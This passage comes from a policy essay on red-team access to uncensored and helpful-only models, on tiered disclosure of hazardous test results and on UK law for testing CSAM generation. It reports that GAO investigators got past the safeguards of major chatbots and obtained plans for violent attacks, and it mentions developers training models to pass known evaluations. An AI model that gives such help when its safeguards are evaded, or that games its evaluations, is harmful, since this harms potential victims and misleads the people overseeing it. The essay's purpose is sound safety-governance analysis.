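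The Code also requires signatories to use qualified outside evaluators before release. Where appropriate, these evaluators must get access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". They must also get enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most tests. After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the version with the fewest mitigations. They must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow certain conditions, including one on when they may publish.

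These rights are stronger than those researchers have elsewhere, but a reluctant company can limit them. Because the Code includes the words "if it exists", a company without a helpful-only version does not have to build one. The Code also sets no figure for an "adequate number". A company may give fewer evaluators access to the helpful-only version than to the ordinary one and may apply stricter criteria. It can skip outside evaluation before release if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the new model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment.

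The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on these models were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Stronger enforcement would do little about models that people can already download. Meta's Llama models were the basis for 4,386 of the repositories in the census, and Alibaba's Qwen models came next. Neither company is on the Commission's list of signatories, though both can comply with the Act in other ways. Neither can now change the altered copies on other people's computers.

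### Levels of access

The Code asks for "appropriate" access without saying what a particular test needs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

- At level 1, evaluators can send requests and read the answers. They can use helpful-only versions, switch off filters and read the model's written reasoning.
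- At level 2, they can also train the model further on their own data and see how likely it considered each possible next word.
- At level 3, they can inspect and change the calculations inside the model.

Evaluators also receive more documents at each level. Charnock and colleagues consider level 1, which gives at least 20 business days of testing, the minimum under the Code, but they note that two outside organisations had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes more mundane obstacles, such as very low request limits and updates that invalidate earlier results halfway through a test.

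The levels mainly rank how much of a model's workings an evaluator can see, so they are more useful for protecting trade secrets than for judging how dangerous the model's answers may be. A helpful-only model belongs to the lowest level, even though a malicious evaluator could ask it to help with a cyberattack, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. An evaluator at level 3 might study a model's internal workings while asking it only harmless questions. A developer that tightened security only at the higher levels could therefore protect its designs but leave its model's most hazardous answers poorly protected.

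Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, use the same three levels to map security threats. They consulted 39 experts, with support from Google, and considered only closed models. Some of the dangers they list are ordinary, such as a stolen password or an account that still works after the test has ended. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions including accounts that expire automatically and logs of what each evaluator did.

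A developer that can read an evaluator's requests could train its model to pass that particular test, so the Code forbids companies from storing or analysing evaluators' requests and answers without permission. Google, xAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that they kept no such records. Keeping no records protects the test, but nobody at the company would notice if an evaluator began asking for help with a real attack. An independent body could instead hold the logs and open them only after an incident.

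### Identity checks

Another approach is to check the user. Banks must verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious payments, under rules known as *know your customer*. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI tools that design proteins and other biological molecules. It argues that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a new protein will be dangerous, so checking whether the user is trustworthy makes more sense.

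Under their plan, a researcher who wants to use a powerful tool applies through a university or other institution, which confirms the researcher's identity and vouches for the project. The company that runs the tool decides which institutions to trust, and may consider whether they have an institutional biosafety committee. It then screens the tool's outputs and watches for behaviour that does not match the stated purpose. A vaccine researcher who generated proteins like those of the flu virus would trigger a check and then carry on, but someone who claimed to study mitochondria, the structures that power cells, would find the same proteins harder to explain. Companies would share lists of people and institutions that had abused their access.

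Parts of this would transfer well to red teaming. A university could vouch for a group that wanted to use a helpful-only model, and the group would have a reason to behave because the whole university could lose access if it didn't. The monitoring would be harder to adapt, because a red team routinely asks for fraudulent emails and malicious code, just as a criminal would. The group would have to state a specific purpose, such as testing a filter for investment scams, so that monitors could notice a sudden interest in hospital networks.

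Having a biosafety committee is also a doubtful sign of trustworthiness here. It shows that an institution is used to reviewing risky work, but the committee's members may know nothing about language models. A more basic problem is that identity checks need a company that controls access. Feldman and colleagues rely on the fact that many biological tools run on their owners' servers, but someone with a model on their own laptop can use it without an identity check.

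### If anyone can download a model, why restrict a red team?

If a university forbids its red team to use uncensored models, a fraudster can still download the same models. The ban therefore protects nobody from the fraudster, and it may leave the university's chatbot less well tested. This argument from marginal risk is largely right about the uncensored model itself. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms, so one more copy on a university computer makes no practical difference.

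The EU Code reflects similar reasoning. Signatories must protect their models against theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. Oathout and colleagues apply the argument to refusals. If a leading model refuses to explain to a developer how a port scanner (a tool that looks for open connections on a network) works, the developer loses help, while an attacker can use a more permissive model.

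But the argument holds only if the downloadable model is as good as the restricted one. Closed models have kept an advantage in at least some dangerous subjects. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. A stolen helpful-only version of one of those leading models could therefore give a hacker capabilities that a free download could not. It makes sense to guard such versions, and to relax the rules if freely available models catch up.

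The comparison also has to be made separately for each subject. A downloadable model may write insults as well as any closed model but be much worse at finding flaws in banking software. A developer could then let many outside testers use its helpful-only version to test for abuse and harassment, but only a few to test for hacking.

The argument is weakest for outputs that somebody has sorted and checked. Suppose a red team asks an uncensored model for 1,000 sets of instructions for opening a particular lock, and one in twenty works. A burglar with the same model could generate the same instructions but would not know which ones work, and would need about twenty attempts on average to open the lock. If the red team then hires a locksmith to test all 1,000 and mark the 50 that work, a burglar who obtains the marked file needs only one attempt.

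A burglar could have downloaded the model for free and generated the 1,000 answers, but could not have downloaded the locksmith's marks, which show the 50 good ones. Publishing all the answers with the marks would therefore be about as risky as publishing only those 50, while publishing them without the marks would add little to what the model already offers. A team could release the unmarked answers, keep the marks private and use them to score other people's filters for them.

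A burglar who tries nineteen wrong answers on a lock loses an afternoon, but a single failed attempt to make a dangerous chemical could injure the person making it, use up scarce materials or attract the police. Knowing which answer works therefore matters far more for the chemical.

With a better model, one where nineteen answers in twenty worked, the locksmith's marks would hardly help the burglar, because almost any answer would do. Restricting the file would then achieve little, and the model itself would be the main danger. It would be too late to do much about a downloadable model, but the developer of a helpful-only model would have a much stronger reason to limit who could use it and what they could take away.

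An answer is better judged by how close it brings someone to causing harm than by where it came from. Oathout and colleagues score answers roughly this way, by asking what the user would still have to supply. Someone given an explanation of an attack still has to write the code and find a target, while someone given working code only has to choose the target. A red team could ask the same question about its own files before deciding how to store them.

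### The cost to academics and small teams

Strict rules on access would burden small teams much more than large developers. A large developer has its own helpful-only models, a security department and lawyers. Upadhayay and Behzadan, the two university researchers who built a filter for 132 languages, used an uncensored model that they could run themselves. If a team like theirs had to obtain a licence and build a secure facility before downloading a model, it might well give up, leaving even more of the testing of AI systems to the companies that sell them.

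Hurel and colleagues warn that tight restrictions have already limited where independent researchers can run meaningful tests. They cite an argument that overly strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". Losing independent research would hurt some subjects more than others, because companies have good commercial reasons to test their products in English for the harms that lead to lawsuits, but less reason to check how a filter handles threats in a language with few paying customers.

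The main reply is that controlled access can be cheap for the people who receive it. The EU Code requires companies to give evaluators free access after release, and evaluators who work through the developer's servers do not need expensive computers or secure storage for the weights. Feldman and colleagues propose that an institution could sponsor an independent researcher who has no employer to vouch for them. Some costs are also justified, because a small team can leak a dangerous file as easily as a large one, and the harm from its misuse does not depend on the team's budget.

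Sponsorship may work less well than this suggests. A university takes on a risk when it vouches for a stranger and gains little in return, so many would probably decline. Feldman and colleagues regard a refusal as a useful sign that the person may be risky. It could equally mean that the university's lawyers were busy, or that the researcher lived in a country with few institutions that American companies recognise. Treating refusals as warnings would put such people under suspicion because they lacked connections.

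Basing the rules on the outputs would avoid much of this burden. Two students who wanted to generate insults for a chat filter could download an uncensored model without permission. A wealthy company that planned to pay chemists to check a model's answers about poisons would first need an independent review, even if it used the same model.

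## 2024 to 2026: rules for disclosing the results of hazardous tests

After a company has paid chemists to check a model's answers about poisons, it must decide what to disclose. Customers want to know whether its filter works, and other developers could learn from its method, but the answers that the chemists marked as correct could help a poisoner. *Tiered disclosure* means publishing some findings, sharing others with trusted parties and keeping the rest private. In 2025 several organisations began to set out which findings belong in each tier. They focused mainly on biology and chemistry, so most of the detail doesn't apply to teams testing for content such as insults.

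### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts 18 kinds of information from biological safety tests by who should see them. It recommends that teams share information more widely only if they are highly confident that doing so will not help attackers or give them ideas. For some kinds of information, marked with an asterisk, the proper audience may depend on what the test found.

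| Audience | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question; field of biology; general method; method and results for any public benchmark; participants' backgrounds; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations |
| Trusted networks | Complete threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation\*; how the team enhanced the model\* |
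| Those responsible for fixing the problem | Specific vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

If a team tested whether a chatbot can help people fix failed laboratory procedures, for example, its public report would state whether the test was a benchmark (a fixed set of questions), a red-team exercise or a controlled trial, and how much biology the participants knew. For a benchmark, it would include one sample question, without hazardous details such as the name of a virus. The report would give the chatbot's accuracy, compare it with people's performance if people took part, and state the general level of risk with and without safeguards. It would also list weaknesses, such as a sample too small to detect a modest effect.

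Trusted networks can include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. Their members would also see the *threat model*, which describes who might cause harm, how, and what the chatbot would contribute. Even they would see little of the threat model for the most serious threats.

The private tier is for information that the developer, the evaluators or national security officials need to act. If the testers found a specific way to make the chatbot reveal hazardous information, they would tell its developer and perhaps the government. They could tell more people once the developer had fixed the fault, or after a set period (the Forum gives 12 months as an example).

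This arrangement suits a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, but not an uncensored model, whose downloaded copies nobody can fix. A team that found something dangerous in such a model would need a different reason to publish after 12 months, such as evidence that the information had become common knowledge.

### When the results change what a team may publish

Eight of the 18 kinds of information have an asterisk, so a team often cannot decide what to publish until it has seen its results.

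The Forum recommends, for example, that a team state which models it tested, so that others can interpret the results and repeat the work. But it warns against drawing "undue attention" to models that are especially good at producing harmful information and have poor safeguards. It also says that a team should name a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts can then help to reduce the danger. Uncensored models fit both descriptions, so the Forum's advice gives reasons both for and against naming them.

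The argument for naming an uncensored model is weaker than usual when the experts could not repair it. A team could instead publish the model's approximate size and how often it refused, and give the name to researchers who had a reason to ask. Readers would then know roughly what kind of model had written the test material, without getting a recommendation for what to download.

Results also affect how much a team should reveal overall. According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a team claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Such results contain little that anyone could misuse, and outsiders need the details to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Each choice is sensible on its own, but together they leave readers with less evidence about dangerous models than about safer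 ones.

The experts also disagreed about how much to disclose about *model enhancements*, the extra work testers do to bring out a model's full ability, such as connecting it to other software or training it further on relevant material. Suppose a model answers 30% of a test correctly when asked plainly, but 60% after engineers have spent 200 hours improving it. Reporting only the 30% figure would make the model look safer than it is, but readers who saw only the 60% figure would not know whether a lone amateur could get the same performance in an afternoon.

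Many of the experts thought teams should publish the details of such work, but too few agreed for the Forum to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum would have teams publish the amount of effort, such as the number of hours, or a general principle, such as the use of software tools. In the example, readers could learn a good deal from "200 hours" about who could repeat the result, but they could not check whether the engineers had done the job well. That matters because a poor attempt to improve a model can make a dangerous one look harmless.

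### Who belongs to a trusted network

The middle tier is useful only if a trusted network exists. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, as the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* explains. The Forum built legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, a company that learns of a new jailbreak from a rival may use it to test its own filter.

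The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but gives no examples. It describes the scheme as a pilot among its six members. It says it is working to include other AI companies and exploring how to share information with governments.

This is more than the biologists had in 2012, when nobody could find a workable way to share the redacted parts of the bird-flu papers. But it does little for a university red team, which would have to find its own trusted recipients. A government institute is an obvious choice, but an expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted warned that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even if only people who need it are supposed to see it.

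### RAND's review before, during and after a project

The Forum's tiers help a team that already has results, but Atanda and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, designed a process that begins before a project has funding. They wrote it for RAND's biosecurity centre, which needed to assess subjects, including AI in biology, that the government's lists of dangerous microbes did not cover. They refined the process's questions in a tabletop exercise and tried them on RAND projects.

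The lead researcher fills in a short form while writing the proposal. The first question is whether the project is likely to create or worsen an information hazard. A researcher who answers "no" can skip the detailed questions about the hazard. One who answers "yes" or "maybe" describes the information, who might exploit it, what harm they might do and what precautions the team would take. The researcher must also describe the benefits, including any that society would lose if the team abandoned the work or kept it secret. The form typically takes less than half an hour.

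If the project goes ahead, the team completes a longer, 16-question form within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the project's midpoint. By then it should have a better idea of what it will find. At the end, before publication, it fills in both forms again and compares the answers with the earlier ones. This last check matters for work with language models because a team can't know in advance what a model will write, even when it knows exactly what it will ask.

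On the longer form, the team scores likelihood from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly") and consequences from 1 ("negligible impact") to 5 ("catastrophic impact"). The likelihood scale is a simplified version of one that American intelligence agencies use. The team averages its scores and uses the averages to derive one final score on each scale. It then looks up the two final scores in a five-by-five grid, which places the project in one of four risk classes.

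| Risk class | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Carry on without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Carry on, but publish without hazardous information such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Carry on, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

A project with a final likelihood score of 3 and a final consequence score of 2, for example, falls in the intermediate class.

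The grid makes decisions easier to compare, but it discards information. Atanda and colleagues point out that a probability of 0.01% and one of 1% can both receive the lowest likelihood score. If the harm would be equally bad, the expected harm is a hundred times greater at 1%. They advise reviewers to take special care with unlikely catastrophes and perhaps calculate the expected harm directly. Averaging can also hide high scores that a reviewer would surely want to know about. Two likelihood scores of 5 and two of 1 have the same average as four scores of 3.

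The scores are also only as accurate as the team's guesses. Several questions ask how well the authorities could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace who was responsible. A biologist or programmer may not know, and the instructions accept "I don't know" as an answer. The organisation's leaders are supposed to examine these answers more closely.

Those leaders decide whether to approve a project, demand precautions or stop the work at any stage. For a new or difficult hazard, they can convene an independent review body of inside and outside experts, but it only advises. Atanda and colleagues admit that self-regulation can fall short. They suggest that institutions keep a log of decisions and consider publishing anonymous case summaries or overall statistics. Statistics would be particularly useful if they showed how often reviewers had restricted something that a team wanted to publish.

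### What readers need in order to judge a test

If a company announces that its model scored 40% on a test of dangerous chemistry, readers cannot tell whether this is alarming unless they know how hard the questions were, how well chemists did and whether the model's safeguards were on.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting such results, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM stands for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The checklist applies to benchmark tests in chemistry and biology. It covers only the quality of the report, so a company could satisfy it with a perfect description of a badly designed test.

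Under the checklist, a good report explains which threat the test is relevant to and what score would suggest that the model is dangerous or safe. It gives the number of questions, the grading method and an example question with the model's answer. If experts graded the answers, it describes the experts and states how often they agreed. If another model did the grading, it names the model and states whether anyone compared its grades with people's. It also reports the uncertainty in the score, and either reports how people performed on the test or explains why a comparison with people would not make sense.

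Some of the requirements concern judgement more than measurement. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anybody notable disagreed. These details would help readers recognise a rushed conclusion, and publishing them would seldom help an attacker.

The European Union's Code of Practice has looser rules for public reports. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. The summary of a model report must describe the test results and safeguards in general terms. A signatory may leave out anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary for a model that is similar to, or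 safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions.

The table compares the Forum's tiers, STREAM and the Code on the points where they differ most.

| | Forum's tiers | STREAM | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Name it, unless this would expose a dangerous weakness | Give the exact version | Measure 10.2 does not specify |
| Enhancements to the model | Share the details only with trusted networks | Describe them in sufficient detail | Measure 10.2 does not specify |
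| Commercial secrets | May stay private | Not among the stated reasons for omitting details | The company may remove them |
| Who can check what the public cannot see | Trusted networks or those who need the information | An independent third party, whose statement appears in the report | The EU's AI Office, on request |

STREAM and the Forum's tiers conflict over enhancements, but STREAM offers a way around this and similar conflicts. If a detail is too hazardous to publish, the company gives it to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in its report. Readers still do not see the detail, but they no longer have to rely only on the company's word.

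The Code also requires signatories to give the AI Office detailed descriptions of their tests and results if it asks, and to keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The public may never learn whether the AI Office asked or what it concluded. The Code binds only companies that signed it, so it would not govern a university team that had downloaded somebody else's model.

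### A thousand answers under both frameworks

In a hypothetical example, such a team wants to test a commercial filter that should block dangerous answers about biology, so it has an uncensored model write 1,000 answers to biological questions. Two experts read them all and rate 985 as harmless, because the answers are vague, wrong or common knowledge, and 15 as useful to an attacker. The filter blocks nine of the 15 and lets through 965 of the 985.

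Under RAND's framework, the review would have begun before the model wrote any of these answers. When asked whether the project might create an information hazard, the lead researcher writes "maybe" and proposes to keep the answers on a computer with no internet connection. The university's leaders agree. Six weeks into the project, the model has written 200 answers and the experts have rated three as useful. The team's final scores are 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences, which put the project in the intermediate class. The work can continue, but the team should publish without its methods or sensitive data.

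At the end, the team repeats the assessment with all 15 useful answers. If the project is still in the intermediate class, the team can publish how well the filter did. If one of the last answers is much worse than expected and pushes the project into the high class, the recommendation is to release none of the results publicly. A single answer could therefore prevent people from learning about the filter's other failures. Atanda and colleagues describe their recommended actions as a starting point, so the leaders could avoid this by locking that answer away, assessing it separately and letting the team publish the rest.

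Under the Forum's tiers, the team would sort its information piece by piece. It could publish its research question, its general method, the experts' qualifications and a harmless example. Trusted researchers could see the detailed method and the threat model. The 15 answers and the experts' notes on them would stay private, though the filter's maker would need to see the six that got through. The team should not publicly connect the filter's name with the weakness until the maker had fixed it.

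The Forum's general rule would keep the 985 harmless answers private because they are part of a private dataset. But they pose little risk of misuse, and other researchers could use them to check whether a filter blocks too much, so the team could reasonably publish them after reviewing them again. It would have to leave out the 15 dangerous questions as well as their answers, because the unanswered questions would show an attacker exactly what to ask an uncensored model.

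Publishing the harmless answers would not let others check the main result, however, which is that the filter missed six of the 15 hazardous answers. All the evidence for that is in the private file. Anyone who ran the filter on the 985 public answers would find that it handled 965 correctly, or 98.0%, close to its score of 97.4% (974 of 1,000) on the full set. They might conclude that the team's work was sound and the filter excellent.

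The third party that McCaslin and colleagues recommend would be most useful here. A government institute could read the 15 answers, run the filter on them and confirm the result in a signed statement. The team should also report how uncertain the result is. A filter that blocked nine of the 15 answers might block anywhere from about a third to about four-fifths of similar answers in the long run. A customer deciding whether to buy the filter would want to know that range, and publishing it wouldn't help an attacker.

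The two frameworks complement each other reasonably well. RAND's process makes somebody consider the danger while the team can still change its plans, for example by having the model write deliberately flawed answers. The Forum's tiers are better for sorting the team's results, because the team does not have to make a single decision for the whole project.

### The chatbot tests of 2026

A real case shows what can go wrong when investigators publish too little. In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, reports that each produced a feasible plan for a violent attack in less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered safeguards every time and got round them with common techniques. Although these were ordinary commercial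 chatbots, GAO, like the imaginary team, held material that it could not responsibly publish.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO redacted specific results and information about the models, and did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan. GAO shared its findings with the companies on request.

Readers do not need the plans, but the other omissions made the results hard to use. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models, and readers cannot judge how much that matters without the model details. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request, and said it took the finding seriously. But it also said it could not verify GAO's findings, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). Senator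 Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans hearings on AI risks in the new Congress, where members will discuss evidence that Anthropic says it cannot check.

GAO tested each chatbot once, according to ABC News, so the results show that these failures can happen, but even fuller disclosure would not have shown how often. Bureau of AI's *How to Validate a Scary AI Red Team Result*, a checklist on an AI governance website, recommends repeating such tests many times, reporting how often the harmful behaviour appears, and writing down what counts as a "viable" plan before anyone grades the answers. These steps would have helped here without requiring GAO to publish anything dangerous.

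The same checklist's criticism that nobody knows who judged the plans viable is unfair. GAO says it verified the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and ABC News reports that the experts included a bomb squad commander. Mascaro adds that the investigators found mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place. Disclosing this kind of detail makes a finding more believable and carries almost no risk.

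GAO also says that the information in the plans "wasn't new", and that the chatbots added speed by assembling it within hours instead of weeks or months. Researchers could safely test this claim about marginal risk by giving some people a chatbot and others only a search engine, timing both groups on the same task, and publishing the times but not the plans.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, instead named the chatbots it tested. In November and December 2025 it worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots on 18 scenarios in which a teenager seemed to be planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists all ten. Eight were willing to help. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attacker. Parents could use these results to choose a chatbot for a child,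 and each company had to answer for its own product.

Naming the worst chatbots tells an attacker where to begin, but the attacker could learn much the same by trying several in an evening, and companies can improve chatbots that run on their own servers. As a reasonable compromise, GAO could have told each company privately what its chatbot had done, allowed a fixed time for repairs, and then published the names and versions. It could have kept the plans themselves secret permanently.

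### Who checks what the public cannot see

Critics of secrecy have good historical reasons for suspicion. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, tobacco companies funded flawed research, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. They complain that AI safety reports often leave out basic information about methods, though they do not accuse AI companies of similar misconduct. Companies sometimes alter published tests without fully explaining how. For example, OpenAI turned a benchmark's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones for its o3 model. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can no longer compare o3's score directly with scores on the original.

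The rules can serve the companies' interests. The Forum's members make the models that its tiers cover, and they would rather not publish embarrassing results. The Forum's reasons for keeping training data private include "proprietary concerns" as well as the risk of misuse. Measure 10.2 permits removals for either commercial or safety reasons and does not require a company to state which applied, so readers cannot tell why information is missing from a report.

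The main reply is that the danger is real. Atanda and colleagues describe how al-Qaeda used methods from leading scientific journals in an anthrax programme, although it never carried out its planned attack. Companies are also well placed to write the first version of the rules, because they run many of the tests and know which details would help someone defeat a safeguard. They can also share details they withhold from the public with outside bodies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with bodies such as government AI institutes, though it argues that fuller public reports would let more experts suggest improvements.

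McCaslin and colleagues agree with the Forum that companies should leave hazardous details out of public reports but include the main findings and limitations. They disagree mainly about who should check the unpublished details and whether the checker's opinion should be made public.

A third party's statement is adequate only if the third party is independent and has seen enough evidence. A body that can lose access to a company's models, as the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to one of Anthropic's, may hesitate to put an unwelcome statement in that company's report. The statement can also be too vague. "We reviewed the evaluation" could mean a week of repeating tests or an hour of reading slides. A useful statement would say what the reviewers saw, whether they repeated any tests and whether they disagreed with the company's conclusion.

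Companies could also mark each omission in a public report and give the reason for it. The third party could then check whether the passages marked as hazardous really were, and readers could be more sceptical of a report whose omissions were mostly for commercial reasons.

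## 2024 to 2026: testing when the output itself is illegal

Locked files and trusted networks are useful only if somebody may lawfully hold the material. A red team can usually keep a secure file of answers about poisons without breaking the law, but possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) explains that British law treats computer-generated abuse images in the same way as photographs.

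### How a successful test can become an offence

A company may want to test whether its image generator would produce CSAM for a determined user. If the safeguards stop every attempt, the tester has made no illegal image and the company has some reassurance. But if one attempt gets through, the tester may have committed a serious offence by finding a fault the company needed to know about. Nobody knows the result in advance, so a cautious lawyer may advise against the test.

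In November 2025, the Home Office wrote in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for CSAM or faced "significant legal risk" if they did. They therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. Later that month, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution for illegal images they created (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

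Language models can cause the same problem with text alone. A 2015 law made it an offence to possess written guidance on sexually abusing children. A red team that asked an uncensored model for reference answers on this subject could end up possessing an illegal document. The team might have a defence if it could show a legitimate reason for having the document, but police, prosecutors or a court would have to agree.

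A company can do some checks without producing anything illegal. It could disconnect the image generator and test only the filter that screens written requests. It can also remove known abuse images from its training data, as the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) recommends. The foundation, a British charity that finds such images online and gets them removed, keeps a list of digital fingerprints of more than three million of them. These checks are worth doing, but they don't show what the complete system would produce if a request got past the filter.

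### The UK's new offence

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026. In England and Wales, section 72 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "child sexual abuse image-generator". The term covers anything made or adapted to create such images or help create them, including programs, data files and online services. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, a director who consented to it is also guilty. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

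AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were already illegal in the UK, but models specially trained to make them were not. According to the UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders adapt ordinary models by training them on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. The government says the Act's new offence will not criminalise AI developers, because it targets people who adapt models specifically for this purpose.

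An uncensored general-purpose model held by a red team is not obviously "made or adapted" to create abuse images, even if a user could get it to do so. But a factsheet does not bind a court, and the offence does not depend on what the holder plans to do. A team that knowingly downloaded a model adapted for abuse would possess a generator even if it only wanted to study the model.

The Act contains a few defences, which the accused has to prove. One protects people who received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Another protects people who did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what they had. Others cover the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom and people helping it with online safety, and anyone acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Internet companies have separate protection for material that merely passes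 through their systems, or that they store unknowingly and remove promptly once they find out.

None of these mentions safety testing. A company could argue that it tests its model to prevent crime, which may be a reasonable reading of the words. Courts could not have considered this argument by late August 2026, because section 72 was not yet in force. Even if the argument worked, it would apply only to the charge of having the generator. Any images the test produced would fall under older offences.

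### The defence for authorised testers

Parliament dealt with testing separately, in section 111 of the Act. The section allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give a defence to people the Secretary of State has authorised to test technology. It gives no protection until those regulations are made. Authorised people may test whether somebody made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, or whether a tool could be used to create it. The power therefore covers both a suspicious model from an underground forum and an ordinary commercial chatbot.

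An earlier version of the bill covered only testing related to child sexual abuse. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Hanson wrote that the government wanted to add extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. It also wanted testers to be able to check for other kinds of child abuse material, such as advice on grooming. This last addition makes the defence relevant to language models as well as image generators.

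Section 112 of the Act lists the offences for which regulations can provide a defence. They include making or possessing indecent images of children, and possessing a tool for generating them, guidance on abuse, or extreme pornography. They also include sharing intimate images of adults and creating fake ones. Even *requesting* a fake one is listed, which suggests that a tester might need protection even if the model refused.

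The list omits two further pornography offences that the same Act creates in sections 106 and 107. A tester accused of possessing such material could try to prove a legitimate reason for having it, which is a defence to both offences. The Secretary of State can add offences to the list by regulations. Until these two are added, a team would have to check which legal category each unwanted image fell into, because a model does not sort its output that way.

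The government has given examples of who might receive authorisation. Its announcement mentions AI developers and child protection charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, and the Home Office memorandum adds officials in government departments. Universities are not among the examples, but the Act does not exclude them.

Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, because they would create a defence to very serious crimes. Parliament would not vote on individual testers. The Home Office regards choosing them as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process", and wants to add testers quickly as technology changes. This is sensible when a new model needs testing within weeks, but outsiders would have to rely on ministers to explain why one organisation received permission and another did not.

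### What the regulations have yet to settle

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026. Nobody can use the new defence without regulations, and none appear to have followed, even in draft.

The Act has no rules on how testers must store, share or delete what they produce. Regulations under the Act may attach conditions to an authorisation, let ministers suspend or withdraw it, and charge testers for the cost of running the scheme. The government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards for sensitive data, prevent leaks and support the wellbeing of the people doing the testing.

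Deletion will be one of the harder conditions to write. Suppose a charity gets a company's model to produce an illegal image. If the charity deletes the image at once, nobody can leak it, but the company may later dispute that the test succeeded, much as Anthropic said it could not verify GAO's findings about attack plans. If the charity keeps the image until the company has fixed the model, it has to protect the file for weeks. The regulations could require deletion once a second authorised person has confirmed what the image showed, and let the charity keep a record of the request, the model version and the result. For convicted offenders, the Act counts data as deleted only if it is irrecoverable, and the same standard would suit testers.

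The regulations must also define what counts as testing. Filter developers often want harmful output as training examples, as developers did in earlier projects on abusive text. Section 111 covers activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing. A tester could plausibly keep an image for a few days to check whether a repaired filter blocks it. Building a permanent collection to train new filters would be much harder to describe as testing, and it would create the kind of store the safeguards are meant to prevent.

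The Home Office wanted the power to create a new offence, punishable by at most a fine, for authorised testers who break a condition. That would be a proportionate response to, say, a late report. But the regulations will have to state whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defence, because without it they could be prosecuted for the original offences. A charity might reasonably decline to take part if a missed deadline could make its staff suspects in a child abuse case.

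### The American proposals

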